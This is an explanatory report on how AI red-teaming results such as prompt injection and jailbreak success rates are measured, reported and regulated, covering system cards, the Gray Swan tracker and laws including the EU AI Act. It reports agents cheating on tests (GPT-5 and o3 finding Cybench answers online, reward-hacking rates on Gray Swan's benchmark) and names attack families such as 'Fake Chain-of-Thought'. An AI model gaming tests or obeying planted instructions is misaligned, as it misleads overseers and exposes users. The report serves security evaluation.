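A second result will rarely match the first exactly. In the earlier example of 100 goals and an 8% success rate, with equal variances between and within goals, about 95% of reruns on the same goals will be within 5.3 points of the original result if each goal is attempted once. A rerun that gives 12% is therefore consistent with the original. For a new test with 100 different goals, the margin is 7.5 points. Making ten attempts per goal in both tests cuts the margin to 1.7 points for a rerun, but only to 5.6 points for a new test, because the result still depends on which goals are chosen.

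### What to record

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* document, published in July 2026, gives advice to third-party testers on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends keeping full logs of the target model and the judge, along with the model version, provider, code version and all settings. Without these, the logs may be impossible to interpret later. An attack test needs a somewhat longer list:

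| What to record | Why another tester needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version, provider and test dates | A provider can change a model under the same name, and two providers can serve the same model with different compression or context limits |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and tools | Instructions can warn a model about planted text, and an agent with no email tool can't leak data by email |
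| Reasoning setting | Turning reasoning on roughly halved one model's multi-turn rate in Cisco's test |
| Safeguards | A filter may block a response that the model would have given |
| Temperature, other sampling settings and seeds | They affect how often an unlikely response appears |
| Version of the test and its code | Maintainers fix, remove and add goals |
| Attack settings and budget | The same method can be much stronger with more rounds or a better attacking model |
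| Attempts per goal and stopping rule | They determine which rates a reader can calculate |
| Judge, with its version, instructions and settings | A different judge can change the rate even if every response is the same |
| Exclusions | A crashed attempt could count as a success, a failure or nothing |

A reader who doesn't know the stopping rule can get the success rate badly wrong. Suppose each attempt at a goal has a 10% chance of success, and the tester stops at the first success or after ten attempts. A reader who assumes a fixed number of attempts might calculate each goal's success rate and average them, which would give about 24%, because a goal achieved on the first attempt counts as 100%. Dividing all successes by all attempts gives the correct 10% here, but only because the goals are equally hard. If they weren't, the harder goals would take more attempts and pull the result below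 the average success rate across goals.

The International Network also recommends labelling each log as debugging, development or final. For an attack test, these labels would let a reader see whether the published figure came from the only full run or from the most favourable of several.

After a provider retires a hosted model, outsiders can no longer rerun the test, so the logs are the only evidence left to check.

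### A table of verdicts

The most useful single item to publish is a table with one row per goal and a verdict for every attempt. A row might look like this:

| Goal | Family | Category | Surface | Verdicts on attempts 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | E | Fraud | Email | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, error, 0, 1 |

The attack succeeded on 3 of 9 valid attempts, so the goal contributes a rate of 33% to the one-attempt average, or 30% if errors count as failures. It counts as a success in the any-of-10 rate but not in the all-of-10 rate, and the first success came on attempt 3. A reader can leave out the error and use the estimator from the section on repeated attempts to calculate that an attacker with five attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. A reader with all the rows can also reweight the families, calculate a standard error that accounts for the grouping by goal, or apply a different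 rule for errors.

None of this is possible with only a percentage. If a report on the invented test, with ten attempts at each of 100 goals, gave only the 8% one-attempt rate, the any-of-10 rate could be anywhere from 8% to 80%. The table of results by family narrows the range to between 10% and 34%, but calculating the exact rate requires the individual verdicts.

Confidence intervals don't replace the verdicts for each goal. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, an AAIMES Network post on the Canadian government's website, proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations and warns that two models with overlapping intervals may not really differ. But pairing the models' results goal by goal, which requires those verdicts, can reveal a real difference even when the intervals overlap.

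A reader also needs transcripts to check whether the verdicts in the table mean what they seem to mean, because a success achieved by cheating looks like any other in the table. CAISI built a tool to search its old transcripts for agents that had cheated on ability tests. On Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a task by finding the answer online, and one in which o3 had.

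### Fixed tests and adapted attacks

A fixed set of attacks is easy to rerun, but it becomes less informative as developers learn to defend against it. In CAISI's hijacking test, described in the first section, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks much better than the previous version had. A tester who had only those attacks could have rerun them, got similar results each time and concluded that the agent was fairly secure.

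The new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81% on tasks that the red-teamers had held back. If they had measured the rate on the tasks they used to develop the attacks, some of the increase might have come from quirks of those tasks. NIST also reports that the attacks succeeded in the travel, Slack and banking settings, although the team had designed them for the office setting, so the result is unlikely to depend on details of one simulated workplace.

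Each figure is for the strongest attack in its group. If CAISI picked the strongest new attack by its results on the held-out tasks, 81% is probably a little too high, for the same reason that the worst of several families tends to look worse than it is. Chance could hardly explain a 70-point gap, but it would matter for a smaller one.

The International Network suggests a stricter division for tuning capability tests, which would work for attacks too. The tester explores with two to five items, tunes on 70 to 80% of the set and uses the remaining 20 to 30% only for the final result. A small test of 100 goals would have only 20 to 30 left for the final result, and if the attack succeeded on none of 25 goals, the 95% upper bound on its success rate would still be 11%. The Network acknowledges that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of items matters more.

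CAISI released its improved version of the test code. According to the catalogue entry for U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* (the institute later became CAISI), it makes four changes to the original:

- It connects AgentDojo to Inspect, the UK institute's testing software.
- It fixes bugs and removes some low-quality tasks.
- It adds tasks involving large-scale data theft.
- It adds a command-line environment for testing whether an attacker can run programs on the user's computer.

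This list doesn't include the red team's new attacks. Another tester can use the code to run the same tasks, but without the text of the attacks they can't reproduce the 81% result and would have to develop their own. The changes also make "tested on AgentDojo" an insufficient description. AgentDojo's maintainers adopted most of the fixes and the data theft tasks, so even the original project contains different tests depending on when somebody downloaded it.

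For adapted attacks, the tester can make the procedure repeatable, even if the outcome isn't, by recording how many people took part, how experienced they were, how long they worked, what access they had, which tasks they saw and how they chose the final attack. A second team that follows the same procedure may reach a success rate of 60% or 90%. That spread is part of the answer to how secure the system is, and it can't be measured from one team's result.

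The sensible compromise is to run both a fixed set of attacks and attacks adapted to the system. The fixed set shows whether a new version has got worse on known attacks, and the adapted attacks show how it does against someone who has studied it. The tester can then add the new attacks to the fixed set, but shouldn't use the enlarged set to rank systems, because the added attacks are tailored to the system they were developed against.

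### When the prompts are secret

Security testers have good reasons to withhold some material. AAIMES Network gives three examples: test data that contain dangerous information, attack methods that would help malicious users, and prompts that developers might train their models on. It recommends giving the public a general description, while the developer of the tested system and trusted bodies such as government institutes can receive more detail.

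A tester who keeps the prompts secret can still publish the table of verdicts with numbers in place of the prompts, so outsiders can recompute every rate. The tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When a trusted party later reruns the test, everyone can use the hash to confirm that the prompts were the same. Neither step shows that the prompts were good. For that, AAIMES Network suggests explaining how the tester created and validated them, possibly with some artificial examples.

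A tester can detect training on the test by publishing a random part of the goals and keeping the rest secret. Suppose attacks succeed on 2% of the public goals and 10% of the secret ones. If both groups are large enough to rule out chance, the developer has probably fixed the public prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. AAIMES Network warns that developers can generate more training data from whatever is public, so the secret part needs to be large. Scale AI withheld the data for DualChem, its 600-question chemistry test, from developers because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, an executive told FedScoop.

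Sending secret prompts to a hosted model reveals them to the company that runs it. A tester who wants to reuse the prompts needs an agreement that the company won't store them or train on them.

Trusted third parties can rerun tests that the public can't see. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. In March it began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate systems while keeping data confidential. But the models that developers give CAISI often have reduced safeguards or none. Such models are suitable for testing what a model can do, but a rerun to confirm a developer's attack success rate for the protected product would need the same safeguards that customers get.

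NIST also tests models on data it doesn't show to developers. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a program, announced in July 2026, in which outside experts submit the datasets. It begins with models that process both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet measure resistance to attack. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST cautions against reading much into early results because the program has few datasets so far. The same arrangement could work for attack prompts, but readers would have to trust NIST's choice of prompts and its judge.

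### The NIST draft and the Princeton comment

The most detailed US guidance is NIST AI 800-2, a draft that NIST released for comment from January to the end of March 2026. It is voluntary and covers automated benchmarks, mainly for measuring what models can do. In July, the International Network's document still cited the initial draft, and no final version appears to have followed. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published in November, announces another draft on a related subject. Uplift is how much more someone can do with a system's help than without it.

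*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), in which Princeton University researchers give their own views, quotes the passages of the draft most relevant to reproducing a result. The draft lists the number of trials per item as a setting and presents it mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It distinguishes random variation in a model's responses from variation due to the choice of test items, and warns that the prompt format and the test environment can add variation that the statistics don't capture. It suggests that testers consider publishing results for each item as well as the totals, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

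The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective and repeated runs as a basic requirement. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Their measure of reliability includes consistency, which is whether an agent gets the same outcome each time it repeats a task.

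The case for repeated runs is strong, but five is a small number for security testing. If an attack has a 10% chance of working on a goal, all five attempts will fail 59% of the time, making the goal look reliably safe. Consistency also isn't always desirable in an attack test, because an agent that obeys the same planted instruction every time is consistent, and an attacker can depend on it. A tester therefore has to report both consistency and the success rate.

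Princeton University's comment also calls for NIST to treat releasing transcripts as a precondition for meaningful safety evaluation of agents. In a simulated customer service test, the researchers used transcripts to find incorrect charges and refunds that final accuracy scores didn't reveal. Releasing transcripts works well for that kind of test, but a full transcript of an attack test often contains the working attack, so the tester may have to limit access to trusted reviewers.

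### Guidance that leaves out attacks

The International Network excludes safeguard and red-team testing from its document, including automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, but much of its advice still applies to them. It recommends running several trials per item and stating clearly how the tester combined them, and it suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk. It doesn't set a minimum number of trials or recommend what testers with little money should prioritise. The verdict table is a good priority for them, because it costs almost nothing to publish once they have run the test.

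The exclusion leaves open some questions that hardly come up in a capability test, such as how to describe the attacker, when the attacker stops, and how to compare results when each system faced different attacks. The AAIMES Network post helps with deciding what to keep secret, but not with these questions.

Reporting standards have the same limitation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out what developers should disclose about tests of chemical and biological knowledge in the reports they publish with new models. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM assesses only how well a developer reports a test, so a poor test could meet the standard if the developer described it fully.

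*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used the STREAM reporting standard to compare the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Each report contained useful details that the other two lacked, so all three developers could have improved theirs just by including the kinds of details a competitor already disclosed. A similar standard for attack tests would also have to cover the attacker's budget and stopping rule, which don't apply when a model answers a fixed list of questions.

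## What developers and independent testers publish

There is no reporting standard for attack tests, so each developer decides which results to put in its system card. VentureBeat compared the prompt injection results that four developers had published by the end of May 2026 and found that no two matched. The table uses VentureBeat's findings for Anthropic, Google and Meta. The OpenAI column comes from the newer *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

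| Prompt injection results | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May 2026) | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 (9 July 2026) | Google, Gemini 3.x (spring 2026) | Meta, Llama (spring 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surfaces | Tool use, coding, graphical interface, browser | Connectors (links to outside services), search and function calling | No rate | AgentDojo's simulated workplaces |
| Attempts per goal | 1, 10 and 100 for tool use, 1 and 200 for coding and the interface, 10 for the browser | Not stated | None | Not stated |
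| Any-of-k rate | Yes | No | No | No |
| Safeguards on and off | Both | One score, setting not stated | None | Both: 17.6% off, 1.75% on |
| Attacks | Adaptive software, professional red-teamers and a competition | Known attacks, some of them strengthened | None | AgentDojo's public attacks |
| Scale | Share of attacks that succeed | Score, higher is better | None | Share of attacks that succeed |

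Google describes Gemini 3 as more resistant to prompt injection but gives no rate. Meta's figures are for LlamaFirewall, protective software that runs alongside a model and stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that otherwise succeeded. That result may not hold against an attacker who studies the software, since CAISI got far higher success rates on AgentDojo once it wrote new attacks. VentureBeat's comparison leaves out xAI, but outside testers, including FAR.AI and Cisco, have published results for xAI's Grok models.

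Even one developer's scores can be hard to compare across cards. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.963 on connectors in April. The July card lists the same model at 1.000. OpenAI says its comparison scores come from the latest version of each model and may differ slightly from those at launch. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, the attack success rate fell from 3.7% to under 0.05% while the model's name stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 1.000 in July, which is level with GPT-5.5 in the same table but looks like an improvement when compared with GPT-5.5's April score.

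### OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI added new prompt injection results to the GPT-5.6 system card on 3 August. Some of the attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. When GPT-Red attacked Sol, the flagship version of GPT-5.6, directly through chat messages, it succeeded about 0.05% of the time. In tests that hid the instructions in material an agent reads, attacks on Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, about 75 times as often.

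Different tests put the three models in different orders. The table converts the July scores to attack success rates and adds results from Gray Swan's benchmark, which Schneier on Security quotes:

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July, connectors | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI, July, search and function calling | 9.0% | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI, August, average of indirect tests | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |
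| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 20.0% | 30.4% | 43.9% |

Luna looks like the safest of the three on OpenAI's August average and the least safe on Gray Swan's benchmark. Some of the difference may come from counting 15 attempts instead of one, since Luna could have small weaknesses on many goals that repeated attempts are more likely to expose. The attacks also differ. In its post about GPT-Red, OpenAI says it uses the attacker to train its production models, and a model may do better against an attacker it was trained against than against others.

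The Decoder describes a steady fall in OpenAI's own prompt injection success rates from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 Sol. On Gray Swan's benchmark, however, the success rate within 15 attempts barely changed, from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for Sol. The one-attempt rate may have fallen more.

The average of 3.77% also doesn't show how the environments differ. If there were 20 of them, attacks might succeed 3.77% of the time in each, or 0.5% of the time in 19 and 66% in the last. The average would badly mislead a company whose agent works in an environment like the last one. The any-of-k rate is just as uncertain. With 100 independent attempts per goal, an attacker could achieve anywhere from 3.77% to 98% of the goals, depending on how the successes are spread across them.

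According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI said that several of its indirect benchmarks "have been saturated", with accuracy above 97%. That is a low bar for calling a test finished, because if each attempt had a 3% chance of success, whatever the goal, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once about 37% of the time.

A reader also cannot tell whether the 0.83-point gap between Sol and Luna is real. If the attempts on each model were independent, a gap that size would be statistically significant at the 5% level only with about 3,600 or more attempts per model.

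OpenAI published a result for one attack family, a kind of direct attack called "Fake Chain-of-Thought" that GPT-Red discovered. It succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against Sol. That is a large improvement, but it's hard to reconcile with the 0.05% average for direct attacks. If the family still succeeds 5% of the time, for example, it can make up at most 1% of the attempts in that average. Either the family's success rate is much lower than 10%, or it has very little weight in the average, or the two figures come from different tests.

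The Decoder also reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. These are shares of scenarios, not of attempts, so the comparison is fair only if both made a similar number of attempts.

Newer documents don't always report more results. On 6 August, three days after adding the GPT-Red results, OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT. The accompanying document, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), has one prompt injection score for the new Sol, 1.000 on connectors. OpenAI writes that Luna performs on a par with earlier models but gives no score for it. The document has no result for search and function calling, where the July version of Sol scored 0.910.

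### Harm categories without sample sizes

OpenAI reports more detail on harmful content. In its July card, it scores seven models in eight harm categories, using difficult prompts based on real conversations and testing the models without ChatGPT's surrounding safeguards. OpenAI concludes that the GPT-5.6 models perform about as well as their predecessors except on gore. In that category, the share of acceptable responses was 80.0% for GPT-5.5, 70.8% for Sol, 60.0% for Terra and 58.5% for Luna.

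The table has no sample sizes or intervals, but every gore score in it is a multiple of 1/65, so the category probably has 65 prompts. If so, Sol's 95% interval runs from about 59% to 80%, and its drop from GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance. The larger drops for Terra and Luna would be statistically significant if these were the only comparisons.

In the August document, OpenAI states that Sol shows no statistically significant difference from the previous ChatGPT model in most categories. This means little without the sample size. The extremism scores are consistent with a set of 53 prompts, with three unacceptable responses from the old model and five from the new one. Under Fisher's exact test, the new model would have needed 11 unacceptable responses for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, so even a tripling of the failure rate would not have been significant.

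In the same document, OpenAI did report that the share of acceptable responses in simulated conversations about self-harm fell significantly, from 96.7% to 90.1%. OpenAI says it saw no such decline in online experiments and will keep monitoring.

OpenAI tests multi-turn jailbreaks and publishes a chart of what it calls the worst-case defender success rate at different attacker budgets. This chart is closer to an any-of-k curve than anything in its prompt injection results. OpenAI warns that the rate varies more at high budgets, because both the model and the judge have to withstand every attack, and calls the results "directional rather than definitive". This test is also run without the full production safeguards, so it can't show how often a ChatGPT user would succeed.

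The July card also estimates how often Sol produces prohibited content in ordinary use. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimates that 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. This estimate is for typical users, and a persistent attacker could succeed far more often. OpenAI says it tested for changes in each category at the 10% significance level without correcting for multiple comparisons, so chance alone would flag up to one in ten unchanged categories.

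### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Outside testers can run the same tests on every developer's model. Gray Swan (2026) launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December with 17 benchmarks, 12 of which it developed with the chipmaker Nvidia. The tracker has reports on 78 models, according to the site. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

The tracker's benchmarks use different measures. For chemical and biological misuse, it gives the chance that a jailbreak works in one attempt, and for prompt injection, the chance that an attack works within 15 attempts. For reward hacking, it gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, with no attacker involved. The rates in a model's report therefore can't be ranked against each other. A model's prompt injection rate may be several times its chemical misuse rate only because the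 attacker gets 14 more attempts.

Google had given no prompt injection rate for Gemini 3, yet its Gemini 4 Argon did best on the tracker's prompt injection benchmark, as iAfrica reports. A missing figure therefore isn't evidence that a developer's models are weak. The tracker's rates depend on what counts as an attempt. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes the 15 attempts as different attacks, in which case the rate measures resistance to a varied set rather than to one attack repeated 15 times. If the attacks succeed independently, the 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL implies an average success rate of at least 17% per attempt. Argon's 2.3% could come from an average between about 0.2% and 2.3%.

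Gray Swan repeats some tests. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that its reward hacking benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. But 25 scenarios are a small sample of the tasks an agent might face. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. If it cheats either always or never in most scenarios, the 95% margin of error on its cheating rate for tasks in general is about ±19 points, however many times Gray Swan repeats each scenario. That would be too wide to show that it cheats more than Grok 4.7, which cheated in 50.9% of runs. The tracker's front page gives rates to a tenth of a point without confidence intervals.

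In Gray Swan's latest public competition, held from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks. Gray Swan counts each message as an attempt, so the success rate is 2.8%. A multi-turn attack may take ten messages to set up, and all ten count as attempts even if the attack succeeds. Of the participants, 1,179 (26%) broke at least one model.

Some tests also define success more strictly. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes an earlier Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. An attack counted as a success only if it hijacked the agent without the user noticing, so the success rate would presumably have been higher if visible hijackings had also counted.

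Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself, has full editorial control and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. It still has commercial ties to the companies it assesses. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan offers developers evaluations they can cite in their model cards. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. The results don't obviously favor its partners, since Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection. But on 2 December, Gray Swan added prompt injection results for a version of that model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". If a tester's own product appears in its rankings, outsiders should be able to check the result.

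The tracker also isn't fully independent of the developers' cards. Anthropic's prompt injection results for Opus 5 come from a Gray Swan benchmark, so agreement between those results and the tracker's may only show that both used similar attacks.

### Grades from MLCommons

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, publishes grades instead of violation rates. Version 1.0 of its AILuminate benchmark, from December 2024, grades a system from Poor to Excellent on each of 12 hazards, including violent crime, hate and privacy. Most grades depend on how the system compares with a reference built from open models. A system graded "Good" has between half and one and a half times as many violations as the reference, while "Excellent" requires violations in fewer than 0.1% of responses.

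Grades are easy for a buyer to read but hide a lot of variation. If the reference breaks the rules in 2% of its responses, systems with rates of 1.1% and 2.9% both get a "Good". The top grade, which requires a rate below 0.1%, is also hard to verify for a single hazard. The official test has 12,000 hidden prompts, or about 1,000 per hazard if they are evenly divided, but bringing the 95% upper bound on the rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 responses without a violation.

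These prompts are plain requests, so a high grade doesn't show that a system resists jailbreaks. MLCommons released a draft jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, in October 2025. It tests systems with and without jailbreaks and reports the drop in safety, which it calls the resilience gap. A small gap can mean that a system resists jailbreaks well or that it already did badly without them, so buyers need the scores from both tests.

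### One result in three versions

A vendor could describe Sol's results on Gray Swan's benchmark in at least three accurate ways:

| Accurate statement | Decision it suggests |
|---|---|
| "A single attack on GPT-5.6 Sol fails about 97% of the time." | Use Sol for an agent that reads outside material |
| "An attacker with 15 attempts gets through one time in five." | Don't let the agent send money or data without a person's approval |
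| "Sol is less than half as likely as Luna to fall within 15 attempts." | Pay more for Sol instead of choosing the cheaper Luna |

The first statement suits a buyer whose agent rarely meets an attacker, if a successful attack would do little damage. The second is more useful for an agent that reads a public inbox, where anybody can send a second email. The third helps a buyer who has already decided to use one of OpenAI's models, but it would be a poor reason to trust Sol, because both models could be too weak for the job. A buyer with all the figures could also see that Sol did no better than GPT-5.5 and much worse than Claude Opus 5.

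### Arguments against publishing more

Developers have reasons to publish less than they measure. An attacker can use a breakdown by attack family to decide where to start. Suppose that in the invented test from the first section, each family's successes are spread evenly across its goals. An attacker who has the breakdown and uses family E five times has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. Without the breakdown, an attacker who tries all five families in turn needs about 20 attempts for the same chance. Withholding the breakdown therefore helps most when the provider can block attackers after a few attempts.

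Rankings of models could help attackers in the same way, though buyers, who mostly don't test models for jailbreaks themselves, have more to gain from them. FAR.AI itself points out in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) that someone whose request one model refuses can take it to another. But if finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $58, attackers can learn that it is weak without a leaderboard.

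Developers can publish rates without publishing the attacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI has released results from GPT-Red but not the model itself, because it works too well. The name of an attack family can still hint at how the attack works, as "Fake Chain-of-Thought" does, so the developer can wait to publish until it has fixed most of the weakness. OpenAI's announcement gave a rate of less than 10% on its newest model, but the delay doesn't protect customers who still use GPT-5.1. A developer could also delay indefinitely. Security researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish whether or not the vendor has fixed the problem. The same rule could apply to test results.

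Cost is a better argument against running more tests than against publishing the results of tests already run. OpenAI says it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Adding a table with the rate in each environment would cost almost nothing by comparison. A small company may not be able to afford to test enough goals for reliable rates in 20 categories, but it can still publish the counts it has.

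Lay readers may also misunderstand detailed results. VentureBeat warns against comparing OpenAI's 0.963 for GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's 31.5% for Opus 4.8 in the browser, because the first score counts failed attacks, the second counts successful ones, and the tests used different surfaces and attackers. TechRepublic also explains that 3.77% isn't the chance of a real breach. Withholding the breakdown wouldn't prevent these misunderstandings, because they concern single figures. Stating the attacker, surface, number of attempts and safeguards next to each headline figure would do more to prevent them.

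Developers that publish candid results can look worse than those that don't. Anthropic had the highest published prompt injection rate in VentureBeat's comparison partly because it tested a difficult surface and published the result measured without safeguards. A buyer who picked the vendor with the lowest published rate would reward developers that test easy surfaces. VentureBeat advises treating any surface without a published rate as untested, which puts developers that publish nothing at a disadvantage instead. Outside trackers also help because they may publish rates for developers that don't, but both remedies require buyers to know which results are missing.

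If results are too sensitive to publish, a developer can give an auditor the attack success rate in every environment and the text of the attacks. The auditor could then publish the number of environments, the highest success rate and the safeguards in use, without naming the weakest environment. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this would show whether the 3.77% average includes an environment where attacks usually succeed. If the developer pays the auditor, readers also need to know who chose the tests and whether the developer could have stopped the auditor from publishing a bad result.

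## What laws, standards and purchasing rules ask to be reported

Developers choose most of what they publish about attack tests, but laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois now require some developers to report on safety testing. The EU, California and New York laws don't specify a number of attempts or require a confidence interval or a breakdown by attack family. Published summaries of the Illinois law don't mention any of these either.

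| Instrument | Who reports, and to whom | Binding | Repeats | Uncertainty | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developer, to the EU's AI Office on request | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Developers that sign, to the AI Office | Voluntary | No set number | In general terms | By type of risk |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider, to the organisations that use the system | From December 2027 | No | No | By group of people, where appropriate |
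| California SB 53 | Large developers, to the public | Yes | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, to the public and the state | From January 2027 | No | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, to independent auditors | From January 2027, audits from 2028 | None known | None known | None known |
| NIST AI 200-2 (draft) | Nobody | No | Left to the user | Left to the user | Left to the user |
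| CAISI agreement with the General Services Administration | Nobody yet | Not on suppliers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's main duty to test for attacks covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The law presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Annex XI requires the technical documentation to contain the evaluation results, the criteria and metrics, and the method for identifying limitations.

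A developer could satisfy this wording by trying each attack once or 200 times. "State of the art" might eventually be read to require repeated attempts and uncertainty intervals, without any change to the law. Testers would first have to agree on good practice, which NIST said in its AI 800-2 announcement was only beginning to emerge.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its Safety and Security chapter send the AI Office a model report, normally before they release the model. The report covers each systemic risk, including four listed in the Code: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must explain how the developer ran and scored its evaluations. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", but the Code doesn't define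 this as a success rate or a number of attempts. The Code also calls for rigorous, reproducible evaluations and a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, but developers choose the size of the margin.

Developers also have to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Five samples help an official understand what a test looked like, but they are too few to check a success rate. If 8% of attacks succeeded, five random samples would include no successful attack 66% of the time.

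The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 13, the provider must give deployers (the organisations that use the system) instructions that state its level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This is the level against which the provider tested the system and "which can be expected" in use. The duty starts in December 2027, or later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

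The Act requires metrics only for accuracy, so a provider could describe robustness and cybersecurity in words. Article 15 lists several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err, but doesn't require a success rate for each. Article 13 requires providers to report performance on specific groups of people where appropriate. A deployer might learn how accurate a recruitment system is for older applicants, but not how often a line hidden in a CV can make it err.

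### Three state laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and "the results of those assessments", and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't specify how to calculate or break down the results.

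*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that the law leaves developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. To check a percentage, officials would need the counts behind it.

SB 53 also bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If the invented test from the first section measured help with biological weapons, a developer might break this rule by publishing only the 2% median while knowing that one attack family succeeded 33% of the time. The statute contains no guidance on summary figures, so the developer could argue that the median was a reasonable choice.

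New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its most demanding requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), these companies must publish the results of their risk assessments before they release a new or substantially modified model. They must also send the state a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

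New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. It opened a registration portal on 10 November, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit a week later. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will test advanced systems independently and help the state review developers' safety frameworks. The law doesn't require developers to report repeated attacks, but the centre could run them itself.

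Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law's annual independent audits, which check compliance, begin in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a guide for companies from the law firm Baker McKenzie. If auditors measure a developer against its own safety framework, they can confirm that it did the "adversarial testing" it promised, but they can find that it made too few attempts only if the framework specifies how many to make.

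California has begun to regulate AI auditors, though it doesn't require audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws signed in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. Auditors who check compliance with state law will have to register, follow a written procedure that refers to standards from bodies such as NIST, and keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Each report must include the audit's scope, results and supporting documentation. A table of verdicts from repeated runs of an attack test would naturally belong in that documentation, though the law doesn't specifically require one. Registration becomes compulsory in 2029, but the governor has since brought some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year.

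More legislation may follow. Varona's (2026) *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* reports that California published recommendations on 18 November that include safety and security standards for developers. No federal statute sets comparable standards. The White House accord that six companies signed in September provides for external audits, but CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes it as a voluntary, nonbinding pledge.

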